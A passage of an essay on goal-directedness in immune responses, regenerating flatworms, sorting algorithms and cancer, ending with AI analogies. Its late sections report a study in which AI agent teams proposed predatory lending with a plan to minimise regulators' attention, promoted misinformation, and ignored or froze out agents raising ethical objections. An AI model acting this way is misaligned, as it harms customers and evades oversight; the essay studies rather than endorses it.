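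They also tested more than 4,000 single amino-acid changes to this antibody, nearly all that are possible. About 36 per cent of the changes at least halved either the binding or the amount of antibody on the cell surface. Only 3.6 per cent at least doubled the affinity. Even so, in 117 of the 119 germinal centres, the median cell bound IgY better than the original antibody did. The average gain was about sevenfold by day 15 and tenfold by day 20. In simulations with the same mutation biases but no selection, affinity fell to about a third of its starting value by day 15 and a fifth by day 20.

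DeWitt and colleagues call the germinal centre an "imperfect cell sorter". In some germinal centres, the descendants of a single cell took over almost completely, but the cells that founded the largest of these "clonal bursts" ranked only around the 65th percentile for affinity. They estimate that a lineage with a tenfold advantage in affinity doubles relative to its competitors about once a day.

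### A better antibody without a cell that aims at one

That estimate is enough for a small example. A single mutation can raise affinity tenfold, as in the mouse response described in *Activation and maturation of antigen-specific B cells in nonectopic lung infiltrates*. Suppose 1,000 identical B cells mutate once and then stop. Afterward, 800 bind as before, 180 bind ten times worse and 20 bind ten times better. Each day, relative to the unchanged cells, the better binders double and the worse binders halve. The table holds the unchanged cells at 800 for easy comparison. Its last column averages affinity on a logarithmic scale, with the original antibody at 1.

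| Day | Ten times worse | Unchanged | Ten times better | Average affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 800 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 90 | 800 | 40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 45 | 800 | 80 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11 | 800 | 320 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1 | 800 | 2,560 | 5.8 |

Mutation alone lowers the average, because harmful changes outnumber helpful ones. By the end of the week the average is almost six times the original, although no cell has changed its antibody since day 0. DeWitt and colleagues found the same dip and recovery when they fitted a fuller model to cells sampled at different times.

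A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help. In the mice, how often a change appeared correlated much more strongly with how easily the DNA mutates at that spot (0.67) than with the change's effect on affinity (0.22). Of the 104 most helpful changes, 64 required at least two mutations in the same three-letter unit of DNA. An engineer who wanted a tighter antibody could make those mutations deliberately, but only one of the 64 changes appeared in the best cells from the experiment, and none appeared in cells that kept evolving for ten weeks.

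The process looks more purposeful in hindsight. Family trees reconstructed from the surviving cells seem to show rapid early gains because most of the lineages that got worse have died out and are missing from the sample.

### Where the goal lies

A B cell is a poor candidate for having the goal of making a better antibody. If a mutation weakens its receptor, the cell can't detect the loss and reverse it, and its lineage usually dies out.

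The germinal centre does better on the two classical marks of goal-directed behaviour. It shows plasticity, since germinal centres with very different family trees reached similar affinities, and persistence, since mutation keeps lowering affinity and selection keeps restoring it. Selection can fail while mutation continues, as in the simulations, so the germinal centre also seems to meet Nagel's condition for excluding the marble in a bowl. But it is hard to say where one germinal centre ends. *Dynamics of local B cell migration during affinity maturation* (McEnany, Good and Cvijović, 2025) estimates that B cells in human tonsils move to another germinal centre about once every 50 divisions. The largest lineage in a germinal centre often came from a different one.

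A germinal centre improves antibodies' affinity for whatever antigen it is given. Because chicken IgY is not a microbe, a tenfold better antibody against it presumably gave the mice no protection. Affinity is therefore a proxy for protection, much as galactose is a proxy for food in *E. coli*.

A person with hay fever, a common allergy, makes antibodies against pollen, which would do them no harm if their immune system ignored it. Their B cells multiply and the antibodies bind the pollen, but the person would be better off without the response.

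In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body itself. *Transcriptome and IgH Repertoire Analyses* examined a group of B cells from eight patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease that affects many organs. These cells had between 2.8 and 4.7 mutations per 100 bases in an antibody gene, compared with 0.4 in B cells that had not yet responded to anything. The higher figures are typical of cells that have been through a germinal centre. This doesn't prove that these cells were attacking the patients, but it suggests that the process that improves antibodies also runs in people whose immune systems are harming them.

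A past infection can also bias a response. Barbulescu, Bilanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Antibody-mediated feedback modulates interclonal competition in the germinal center*, note that antibodies from earlier responses affect which B cells become active and enter germinal centres after a later immunisation. Suppose a new flu strain shares one part of its surface with an old strain but has changed another. B cells left over from the old infection may respond first to the shared part, even if antibodies against the changed part would give better protection. The old lineages would then multiply, though the patient might stay ill for longer as a result.

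So "the goal of the immune response" can mean more than one thing. If we identify goals by persistence and plasticity, the best-supported answer is that germinal centres pursue higher antibody affinity. Protecting the organism is the function for which natural selection favoured them. This doesn't settle what the immune system as a whole responds to, a question immunologists have answered in at least five ways.

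### Five theories of what the immune system does

A goal sets a standard for failure, so we can compare the theories by what would be a mistake under each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016) traces the oldest of the five to the Australian immunologist Macfarlane Burnet. In 1949 he proposed that the immune system learns before birth which molecules belong to the body, and he later explained that this happens because the cells that would react to them are lost. The surviving cells then respond to anything foreign. On this theory the immune system defends the self, and autoimmune disease is a mistake. But tolerating gut bacteria or a fetus would also be a mistake, or at least an exception, even though animals need to tolerate the bacteria to stay healthy and the fetus to reproduce.

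In 1974 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that antibodies bind one another as well as antigens, forming a network that settles into a balance. In his theory, a microbe provokes a response by disturbing that balance. If the network has a goal, the goal is to stay stable, and destroying the microbe is a side effect of restoring the balance. Immunologists have mostly abandoned the mechanisms Jerne proposed, though some kept his idea that the system's internal state matters as much as what enters the body.

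Irun Cohen compares the immune system to the brain because both combine many signals before responding. Healthy people have antibodies that bind normal parts of their own bodies, and Cohen calls the resulting outline of the body an "immune homunculus". On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some reaction against the self helps monitor and maintain the body. Autoimmune disease would then be a failure to regulate this healthy reaction.

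Polly Matzinger argued in 1994 that immune cells respond to signs of damage or stress, whether the molecules involved are foreign or the body's own. Her danger model explains why a mother can tolerate a fetus that carries foreign molecules. It also helps explain why a purified foreign protein often provokes little response on its own, and why vaccine makers often add irritants such as alum. DeWitt and colleagues mixed alum with their IgY. Hay fever is harder to explain this way, because pollen does no obvious damage before the immune system reacts to it.

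Thomas Pradeu and Edgardo Carosella proposed in 2006 that the immune system tolerates molecules it meets continuously, including those of resident bacteria, and attacks when the pattern of molecules changes abruptly. This single rule covers gut bacteria, persistent viruses and some transplants. The theory has more difficulty with autoimmune disease, where the targets have often been in the body all along, so its defenders have to find a sudden change behind each case.

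These theories also differ on what counts as a failure of the immune system. If the system tolerates a slowly growing tumour, it could be failing to detect altered cells under Burnet's theory, while under Pradeu and Carosella's it may be following its normal rule. The patient dies in either case, so we can't infer which rule the system follows from the organism's interest. Experiments can help, for instance by comparing animals given the same antigen slowly with animals given it suddenly.

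### What "recognition", "learning" and "memory" mean

Immunologists use the same psychological words whichever theory they hold. In *Immunology's theories of cognition* (2013), the philosopher and historian Alfred Tauber argues that their meanings change with the theory. If the immune system is a subject that perceives objects and represents them as self or foreign, "recognition" is something an agent does. Other accounts explain perception without representations or an agent that has them.

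In Burnet's theory, "recognition" is a match between a cell's receptor and a foreign molecule. In Jerne's theory, antibodies recognise one another all the time, and a microbe matters because it interrupts them. "Learning" can mean deleting cells in the thymus or multiplying the better binders in a germinal centre, and neither requires any cell to learn. "Memory" can mean that some B and T cells live for decades, or that a network has settled into a new balance. Stewart (2014), in *Immune self and non-sense*, points out an odd consequence of the classical theory, which is that a system that destroys everything it perceives must be unable to perceive its own body.

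Tauber's argument is a good reason to distrust any inference from the vocabulary of learning and memory to agency. Describing both the immune system and AI systems as learning and remembering without a brain doesn't show that they are agents of the same kind. They may not share any process, let alone the one that makes something an agent.

Ciaunica, Shmeleva and Levin (2023), in *The brain is not mental!*, accept the literal reading. They define cognition minimally, as information processing within a self-organising system, and make what they call the radical claim that all cells are cognitive. A germinal centre probably meets that definition, since B cells with different receptors get different amounts of help and the population changes as a result. But this conclusion depends mostly on the definition, which leaves open whether anything in the germinal centre represents a better antibody.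 That is usually what people want to know when they ask whether it has a goal.

Colaço (2025), in *On Consistently Assessing Alleged Mnemonic Systems*, examines a dispute about whether immune memory is really memory. In 1984 Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy defended taking the intentional stance towards the immune system, partly because it makes errors. Melander replied in 1993 that chemistry would eventually explain those errors without referring to content. Colaço objects that human memory has physical causes too, and that nobody has a complete causal account of either system. He argues that critics apply a stricter standard to immune memory than to human memory, but he doesn't claim that immune memory is really memory.

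These errors come from cross-reactivity. In 2013 Su and colleagues found memory T cells that respond to HIV in adult blood donors who had probably never been exposed to it, but none in newborns. They suggested that the cells had formed in response to other microbes with similar peptides. A news report called these "false memories". Colaço is right that a causal explanation doesn't rule out memory, but whether this is an error depends on what the cell is supposed to remember. The cell is wrong if it represents HIV, because the infection never happened, but not if it only binds a certain range of shapes. Finding the cell in the blood doesn't show which description is correct.

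### Noble's argument from harnessed chance

In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025), the physiologist Denis Noble and Raymond Noble draw a conclusion about AI directly from mutation in B cells. They say that organisms are agents above all because they harness chance. When a new microbe arrives, the immune system raises the mutation rate in a small region of the B cells' DNA, then keeps the antibodies that fit well enough. The Nobles speculate that animals choose in a similar way, with random activity in the nervous system producing options that the animal compares with its problem. This would explain how a free choice can be both reasonable and unpredictable. They think AI as currently conceived does not harness chance in this way, and that adding randomness to an algorithm wouldn't be enough.

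Pae and colleagues support the biological part of the argument. If B cells mutated at the usual rate throughout a burst of ten divisions, about 18 of the 1,024 descendants would keep the founder's sequence in the heavy-chain gene, one of the two antibody genes. In 12 real bursts, about a third of the cells kept it. When the researchers made B cells in mice divide more than usual, mutations fell from 0.67 to 0.12 per daughter cell. They attribute the lower rate to rapidly dividing cells skipping a resting phase of the cell cycle, when mutation normally happens. B cells therefore mutate less when a successful antibody is being copied many times and nothing is removing the bad copies.

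But engineers have used the same combination of chance and selection for decades. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, scores the results, copies the best ones and repeats. Some versions also adjust the size of the changes as they run. Under a rule proposed by Ingo Rechenberg, the program makes larger changes when more than a fifth of its recent attempts were improvements, and smaller ones when fewer were.

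In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions partly at random and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Developers train many language models this way, by sampling several attempts at a task and reinforcing the ones that score well. The Nobles cite a survey of deep reinforcement learning as progress towards imitating human learning, but they don't discuss how it uses random exploration.

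The Nobles' best reply is that people put the randomness into these programs, whereas an organism develops its own. The origins do differ, but no B cell developed the enzyme AID either. It inherited the gene, and natural selection had already shaped when the enzyme acts. If an inherited mechanism can belong to the organism, the Nobles need to explain why a mechanism supplied by an engineer can't belong to the machine. They could answer that organisms maintain themselves and machines don't, but then their argument would depend on self-maintenance instead of chance.

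The Nobles also say that organisms harness chance at many levels at once, from ion channels in cell membranes to social life, and that a machine would have to reproduce this. Most AI systems do use randomness at only a few points. But the Nobles' own model of choice is the germinal centre, which improves antibodies through mutation and selection in one population of cells. They would have to show what the extra levels add to agency, beyond making behaviour harder to predict.

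Unpredictability matters less than they suggest. They say that rerunning a choice need not lead to the same outcome, and DeWitt and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a rerun. The family trees differed widely, but almost every germinal centre ended with better antibodies. Similarly, an evolutionary algorithm started from different random numbers often takes a new route to a solution of similar quality.

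If blind variation followed by selection, as in hypermutation, is enough for agency, some computer programs already have agency. If it isn't enough, hypermutation can't show what organisms have and AI lacks. The Nobles have other requirements that an AI system might fail, including intentionality and the ability to anticipate what other agents will do. Their case for denying responsibility to AI would have to rest on those requirements.

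### The immune system as an "anti-optimizer"

Fruit of Preterition's *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, a short essay posted on a forum in 2026, draws a different lesson from immunity. An optimiser here is a process, such as natural selection or a market, that pushes the world towards states that score well on some measure. The author, who admits to knowing little immunology, calls the immune system an "anti-optimizer" because it holds off microbes that evolve much faster than their host. It has far greater resources than the microbes and "no discernible volition". The essay describes it as more like a thermostat than a schemer, and hints that this might be good news for AI alignment.

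If the description is right, the defence should hold against simple attackers, even fast-evolving ones, and fail when the defender loses its resources or an attacker becomes able to exploit its tolerance. Infections in people with damaged immune systems fit the first failure and some cancers fit the second, but most theories of immunity predict the same. According to the essay, the immune system can't rewrite its own code between generations. That is true of the genome an animal inherits, but its B cells do rewrite their antibody genes, so part of the defence also works by evolving quickly.

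Immune systems improve antibodies even against harmless proteins, such as those in pollen or the chicken IgY, which aren't optimising anything. "Optimiser of affinity" predicts this better than "anti-optimizer" does, because a system defined by its opposition to other optimisers should have little to do when there is no opponent.

The thermostat comparison also fails for germinal centres. A thermostat stops heating at its set point, and a system that both heats and cools corrects errors in either direction. DeWitt and colleagues estimate that the advantage of tighter binding levels off at roughly a thousand times the affinity of their original antibody. Beyond that point, selection barely favours cells that bind more tightly, but nothing pushes affinity back down.

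The essay is right that strong optimisation can happen without anything resembling a will, and affinity maturation is a good example. Its hint about alignment needs more support, because the immune system's limits come from particular features of its design. In a germinal centre, B cells mutate two antibody genes, compete mainly on how well they bind antigen, and depend on a limited supply of T-cell help. Even within those limits, immune responses sometimes destroy the tissues they normally protect. A language-model agent with internet access can affect many more things than a B cell, and its limits depend on how people have trained it and which tools they have given it.

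## Cells that build a body, and cancer cells that stop cooperating

Cells that build a body, or rebuild it after an injury, often produce the normal shape even when something interferes. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, takes this as evidence that groups of cells pursue anatomical goals that no single cell has. His best-known examples are flatworms and tadpoles.

### Flatworms that keep growing two heads

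Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026) describes an experiment that Oviedo, Levin and others published in 2010. The researchers cut off the tail and part of the body. They then briefly put the worms in water containing octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. The worms then regenerated in ordinary water. In some worms, the researchers also cut the nerve cords along the belly, because signals from an existing head can suppress the growth of another. Many worms grew a second head, either in place of the tail or out of the side, and some grew a third.

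According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, the worms grew two heads again when researchers cut them in plain water long afterwards. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol is undetectable after a few hours of rinsing and doesn't alter the worms' DNA sequence, so neither leftover drug nor mutation explains the second head.

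Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, found that their treatment had changed even the worms that grew a single head. According to the Allen Institute, 25 per cent of the treated worms grew two heads and 72 per cent grew one. The researchers at first thought the one-headed worms were unaffected, but when they cut those worms again, the pieces produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio. The Scientist quotes the team's finding that the one-headed worms matched untreated ones in their tissues, stem cells and the activity of key genes that set the head-to-tail direction. They differed in the pattern of resting potential, the steady voltage across each cell's membrane.

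Levin's group explains this as a kind of memory. Ion channels and gap junctions set the voltages of cells across the body, and those voltages affect which cells divide, move and specialise. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* proposes that many tissues, like the brain, record past events in lasting changes to their electrical circuits. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes the voltage patterns as storing rough "anatomical setpoints".

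Biologists also have a chemical account of heads and tails. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* describes how signals at the front of a fragment, including Notum, inhibit the Wnt family of signals and so allow a head to form. Levin's own group has built a detailed model of this kind, in which the body transports signalling molecules in a particular direction and so sets up the gradients that a fragment needs (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019, *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*). The model predicted what share of fragments would regenerate abnormally, including after cuts nobody had tried before.

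A model like this might explain why a worm that already has two heads regrows both, since transport in its middle could run towards both ends. The normal-looking worms are harder to explain. The voltage pattern is the best candidate for how they differ, but it isn't clear that they store a goal. If the ratio held at every cut, about 74 of 100 normal-looking worms would still have one head after one more round, 55 after two and 41 after three (ignoring the few that grow neither form). A set point of either one head or two wouldn't give that result, which looks more like the effect of a switch stuck halfway.

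The two-headed worms are better evidence for Levin's view. They grow back with two heads after each cut, which is persistence, though they have the same DNA as worms that grow back with one. If they have an anatomical goal, the genome alone doesn't determine it, and natural selection is unlikely to have favoured it.

Rorot points out a risk of circular reasoning. Levin's group begins with what neuroscientists know about brains, where electrical signals carry information, and interprets the signals in a flatworm in the same terms. Nobody can then use that interpretation as evidence that brains and bodies process information alike. But Rorot thinks the flatworm research is in a better position than similar work on plants, because it led to experiments that could support the interpretation independently.

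### Tadpoles that correct their faces

Developing bodies can reach the same end by different means, an ability called plasticity. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin describes tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* whose misplaced facial organs took new paths and travelled different distances to produce a normal frog face. If each organ had moved its usual distance in its usual direction, an eye that started in the wrong place would have finished in the wrong place. Levin also describes newts with artificially enlarged cells. Their kidney tubules stay the usual size because fewer cells form each one, and when the cells are extremely large, they bend round on themselves to make the tube.

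In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) found a limit to this ability. They exposed embryos to thioridazine or ivermectin, two drugs that deform the face, and then moved them to clean solution. They measured the tadpoles at the start of feeding and again later, before metamorphosis. In the thioridazine group, the shape of the eye and the angle of the mouth went from clearly abnormal to normal, and the jaw cartilages improved without fully recovering. In the ivermectin group, the defects persisted or got worse, and one measurement of the lower jaw worsened in every animal.

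The severity of the damage doesn't explain the difference. Both groups began with similar defects in one cartilage, the ceratohyal. Its angle returned to normal after thioridazine and moved further from normal after ivermectin. The tadpoles that corrected their faces had slightly higher activity in genes for two enzymes that break down the material between cells, and in a gene that regulates those enzymes. The nerves also differed between the groups, but it remains unclear how a tadpole detects that its face is wrong. (Jones and colleagues counted a feature as corrected once they could find no significant difference from untreated tadpoles, which is weaker than showing that the two were the same.)

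Levin could reply that ivermectin changed the tadpoles' target rather than stopping them from reaching it. The drug opens chloride channels, which can alter a cell's voltage, and in flatworms it has produced second heads. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes an "electric face", a pattern of voltages in the embryo that helps determine where facial features will form. Researchers could test Levin's reply by measuring that pattern in embryos treated with ivermectin and trying to predict the deformed face from it. Without such a test, any failure to reach a target could be explained by saying that the target had changed.

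### Measuring agency by the size of goals

Levin treats agency as a matter of degree and compares systems by how far the largest goal each can pursue extends in space and time. He calls this limit the system's cognitive light cone. A bacterium responds to chemical concentrations around its own body over a few seconds. The cells rebuilding a flatworm produce a structure far larger than any of them over many days, and a person can work towards something that will happen on another continent after their death. In Levin's view, connecting cells through gap junctions enlarges their goals, because the connected group can correct errors, such as a missing head, that no single cell could detect.

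The size of a system's goals is a poor measure of agency on its own, though. A float valve can keep the level of a large reservoir steady for decades, but it can only let water in. A mouse escaping from a cat has a goal that spans a few metres and a few seconds, but it can run, hide, jump or bite. Judged by the size of their goals, the valve would be more of an agent than the mouse. Levin's measure therefore needs to be combined with a measure of how many kinds of obstacle the system can get round.

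A tester can also easily measure the wrong goal in a language-model agent. A request to plan for the next hundred years doesn't show that the agent can pursue anything on that scale. To find out, the tester would have to disturb the agent's work after an hour, a day and a month, and see how long it continues to correct its course.

### When a whole is more of an agent than its parts

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson suggests how to tell whether a whole has more agency than its parts combined. The parts of a system often pull against one another, which he calls frustration. A whole shows agency of its own when it resolves that frustration by accepting more strain now in exchange for less later.

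Suppose a system has two parts, and each can be in state A or state B. The strain is 2 when both are in A, 3 when they differ and 0 when both are in B. If both start in A, neither part will switch by itself, because that would raise the strain to 3. If both parts get to B anyway, the strain has risen to 3 before falling to 0. Watson calls this delayed gratification.

A fast-rolling marble can do the same when it climbs a ridge and drops into a deeper hollow beyond. Watson's account helps with such cases by also requiring that the ability belong to the system and not just to its parts or its design. He says this can happen when experience changes how the parts are connected. In the example, the two parts might come to switch together because they have often done so before, whereas nothing about the marble changes in this way.

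A trained neural network is harder to classify because training changes the connections between its parts. Those changes are based on a score for the whole network's performance, whereas Watson describes learning "without presupposing" any system-level reward. His wording suggests that such a reward is unnecessary, not that it disqualifies a system. If so, a network that learned in training to accept a temporary setback could meet his definition.

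### Agency in a sorting algorithm

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for delayed gratification in short programs that sort numbers. They define a system as having a goal if it can still reach a particular end state, at least to some extent, when something gets in its way.

In an ordinary bubble sort, a program works along a list, compares neighbouring numbers and swaps any two in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they called a cell, its own copy of the rule. A cell moves left if it is smaller than its left neighbour and right if it is larger than its right neighbour. They adapted two other methods, insertion sort and selection sort, in a similar way. Then they "froze" up to three cells so that they no longer moved when the rule required it. Other cells could still push the frozen ones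 aside in some runs but not in others.

The versions in which cells acted for themselves ended with fewer errors than the ordinary programs. Over 100 runs, the bubble version averaged zero errors with one frozen cell that others could move, and 2.64 with three.

To detect delayed gratification, Zhang and colleagues tracked "sortedness", the share of cells in the right order relative to their neighbour. It sometimes fell before rising further. A fall of 4 points followed by a rise of 5 would score (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. With no frozen cells, bubble sort scored 0.24 on average and insertion sort 1.1. With three, the averages rose to 0.37 and 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues concluded that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet obstacles, which would distinguish them from something wandering at random.

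But sortedness can fall while a list is getting steadily closer to the right order. Here is a bubble sort of four numbers, one swap at a time:

| List | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs anywhere in the list out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The last column shows that the first swap doesn't move the program away from its goal, although the middle column makes it look that way. However many cells are frozen, bubble sort and insertion sort swap only neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair from the list. So the backtracking in these two methods, the two in which it appeared to respond to obstacles, depends on the choice of measure.

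There are other reasons to doubt that the cells' behaviour is like tissue repair. The ordinary, centrally controlled programs showed delayed gratification too. Zhang and colleagues also describe their cells' algorithms as "purely open-loop", because no step checks whether a move had the desired effect. They say that real cells build a body through closed-loop control, in which the system detects and reduces its errors, so their model leaves out the feature that they think makes the real process goal-directed.

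Zhang and colleagues found another unexpected behaviour when they mixed cells that followed different methods. Cells using the same method tended to cluster during the sort, although no cell could detect another's method. In a mixture of bubble and selection cells, the clustering measure peaked at 0.72, against 0.65 in a control where the two types followed identical rules. The researchers write that the cells act as though they have an affinity for each other. Their data suggest a simpler explanation, which they also consider. Selection cells need fewer swaps, so they reach their places earlier and end up together. To show that clustering is a goal, someone would have to break up the clusters and see whether the cells re-form them.

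This definition of a goal doesn't separate agents from other systems, because it includes sorting programs and the marble in a bowl that Nagel wanted to exclude. Levin would accept that, since he thinks agency is a continuum that begins with very simple things. But then we learn almost nothing about a system by placing it near the bottom of the continuum, and DiFrisco and Gawne seem right, at least for such systems, that attributing agency adds no predictions. The study is more useful for showing that people can write every line of a program and still not foresee what it does. Surprises are even more likely with language models, because nobody writes the rules they follow, but a surprising behaviour still needs testing before anyone calls it a goal.

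### Cancer as failed cooperation

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes a body as cells cooperating, and cancer as cells cheating on that cooperation. It lists five forms of cooperation and how tumours break each one.

| Form of cooperation | In a healthy body | In a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting cell division | Most cells divide rarely or only under control | Cells go on dividing |
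| Controlled cell death | Faulty and unneeded cells kill themselves | Such cells survive |
| Division of labour | Cells specialise for particular tasks | Cells fail to specialise and form disorganised masses |
| Sharing resources | Blood vessels and other channels supply every cell | Cells attract new blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Maintaining shared surroundings | Cells clear waste and maintain the material between them | Cells destroy that material and invade neighbouring tissue |

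"Cheating" here means breaking a shared rule in a way that gives the cell an advantage. A cell can cheat without a strategy or an intention. A mutation makes it divide a little more than its neighbours, its descendants inherit the mutation, and they become more common. Further mutations can spread in the same way. This is natural selection among the cells of one body, and it can favour cells that will kill the body and themselves with it.

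Bodies have evolved defences against cancer, such as checks that kill a cell or stop it dividing when it starts to multiply. Whales and elephants have far more cells than smaller animals, and so more chances for one to go wrong, but they get less cancer than their size would suggest. In more than 380 post-mortem examinations of captive naked mole rats, nobody found a malignant tumour. Aktipis and colleagues found that division of labour was the most widespread failure. Cells that don't specialise properly appear in every form of multicellular life they surveyed, including plants and fungi.

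In Levin's account of cancer, by contrast, a cell electrically connected to its neighbours takes part in a large goal, such as maintaining an organ. If it loses those connections, its goals shrink to its own scale, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings, much as a free-living amoeba would. On this view, doctors might be able to treat some cancers by reconnecting the cells, even if their DNA is still damaged.

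The two accounts are compatible, because a mutation could make a cell cheat by causing it to lose contact with its neighbours. But they lead to different expectations about treatment. If disconnection is the whole problem, reconnected cells should return to normal and stay that way. If selection among cells is driving the disease, some cells will eventually acquire mutations that stop them from responding to the repaired connection, and their descendants will take over.

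It is also doubtful that anything in a cell shrinks when it becomes cancerous. Healthy liver cells produce a working organ by responding to signals from their neighbours, and they have no representation of the liver to lose. Advanced tumours can also become more organised over time. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that cancer cells may evolve cooperation again, producing growth factors that benefit the whole colony, with some giving up unlimited division to support others. Levin could say that their goals have grown back to the size of the tumour. Selection between colonies of cells explains the same change, and also predicts that it will happen when cooperative clusters outgrow uncooperative ones.

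### Is misaligned AI like cancer?

People who worry about AI sometimes compare a misaligned system to a tumour. *Cancer as a Multi-Agent Alignment Failure*, a forum post by a systems architect and trader, calls cancer "biological paperclip maximizing", after the imaginary AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. It says that cancer cells have lost contact with the goals of the whole, so they act as agents pursuing their own reward, survival and replication. Citing Levin's work, it recommends restoring communication instead of destroying the cells.

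The paperclip maximiser is a poor match for cancer. It is a single agent with a fixed aim, and it would be just as dangerous if it never copied itself. In cancer, cells that happen to leave more descendants become more common, though no cell aims to fill the body with them. There would be no tumour without heritable variation, reproduction and competition, so by Bartha's standard for analogies, an AI system would have to share those features to be comparable to cancer.

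In most teams of language-model agents, a developer starts several copies of one model, gives each a role and shuts them all down when the task is finished. The agents vary because they have different instructions and inputs, but they leave no offspring to inherit the variation.

Evolutionary algorithms do have all three features, because they copy and alter the designs that score best. But a person chooses how the designs are scored, so the process is closer to breeding than to cancer. It would be closer to cancer if a design spread by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

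The closest match to cancer would be a system in which agents can start new agents, write their instructions and compete for limited computing power. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has an altered instruction that leads it to make 10 per cent more copies per round than the others. If the copies inherit the instruction, the share of agents that have it grows from 0.1 per cent to more than 10 per cent in 50 rounds. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the instruction doesn't help with the task. If every new agent starts from the developer's original instructions, the alteration disappears when the altered agent shuts down.

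### Anthropic's study of AI organizations

Teams of agents can go wrong without any of this. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the main results come from one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.1.

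Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a business proposal. The researchers based each one on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company, so the most profitable answer was likely to be harmful. The managers, specialists and "interns" in the consultancy teams emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. The other two were programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles that would get many views, and the false articles were the most popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at the lowest cost.

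On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics, which Shen and colleagues define as following Anthropic's published rules for Claude. In one example from their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans, with a plan to minimise regulators' attention. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

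Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but more than three quarters of the gap remained without the refusals. Another AI model did the scoring and might have favoured cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from teams. The raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72.

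The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and an agent told only to project revenue or search the web didn't consider whether the plan was ethical. Second, when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but approved this one without comment.

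This is almost the reverse of cancer. The agents didn't reproduce, and none gained an advantage over the others by ignoring ethics. The researchers deliberately studied teams that cooperate, not agents that compete for resources. Tumours form when cells abandon the division of labour, but in these teams the division of labour contributed to the harm, because each agent did its own job and nobody was responsible for the result. The teams also cut off agents that were following the team's rules, whereas a body protects itself by killing cells that break its rules.

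The study is also awkward for Levin's view of connection, because connecting agents can make a group more capable and still narrow what its members take into account. The teams could achieve more than a single agent, as Levin would expect. But a single agent saw the whole problem and almost always considered its ethics, while many of the connected agents considered only their own part.

The effect doesn't hold for every model and task. With a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and nearly disappeared on the sepsis task. On the news task, both single agents and teams recommended less misinformation, but the gap between them was as large as before. The OpenAI models in the study showed little consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The organisation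 of the team mattered much less than the model it used.

The bank's team may not have had a rogue agent, so the remedy that cancer suggests, finding that agent and removing it, may not apply. Adding reviewers may not be enough either, since Shen and colleagues report that simple review didn't close the gap. Their account of the causes suggests writing the ethical limits into every piece of the work and making sure that objections reach whoever writes the final proposal.

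Cancer would become a better guide to artificial agents if developers let agents create other agents and pass on their instructions. Researchers could test such a system for an equivalent of cancer by running it twice, once with inherited instructions and once with every new agent reset to the original instructions. If harmful instructions spread only in the first run, the system has something that works like a tumour, and resetting the agents should stop it.

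## Natural selection and human goals as a model for training AI

The comparison with cancer applies only to AI agents that copy themselves and compete. People who worry about AI more often compare natural selection to the training of a single AI system. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured traits that spread the genes behind them.
2. It gave people desires for things that used to go along with leaving descendants, such as sweet food and sex, but no general desire to spread their genes.
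3. Once people could get those things without the benefit to their genes, through confectionery and contraception, many of them did.
4. Training an AI system also favours whatever behaviour scores well, regardless of what inside the system produces it.
5. So an AI system trained towards one goal may come to pursue something else that went along with it in training, and nobody may notice until conditions change.

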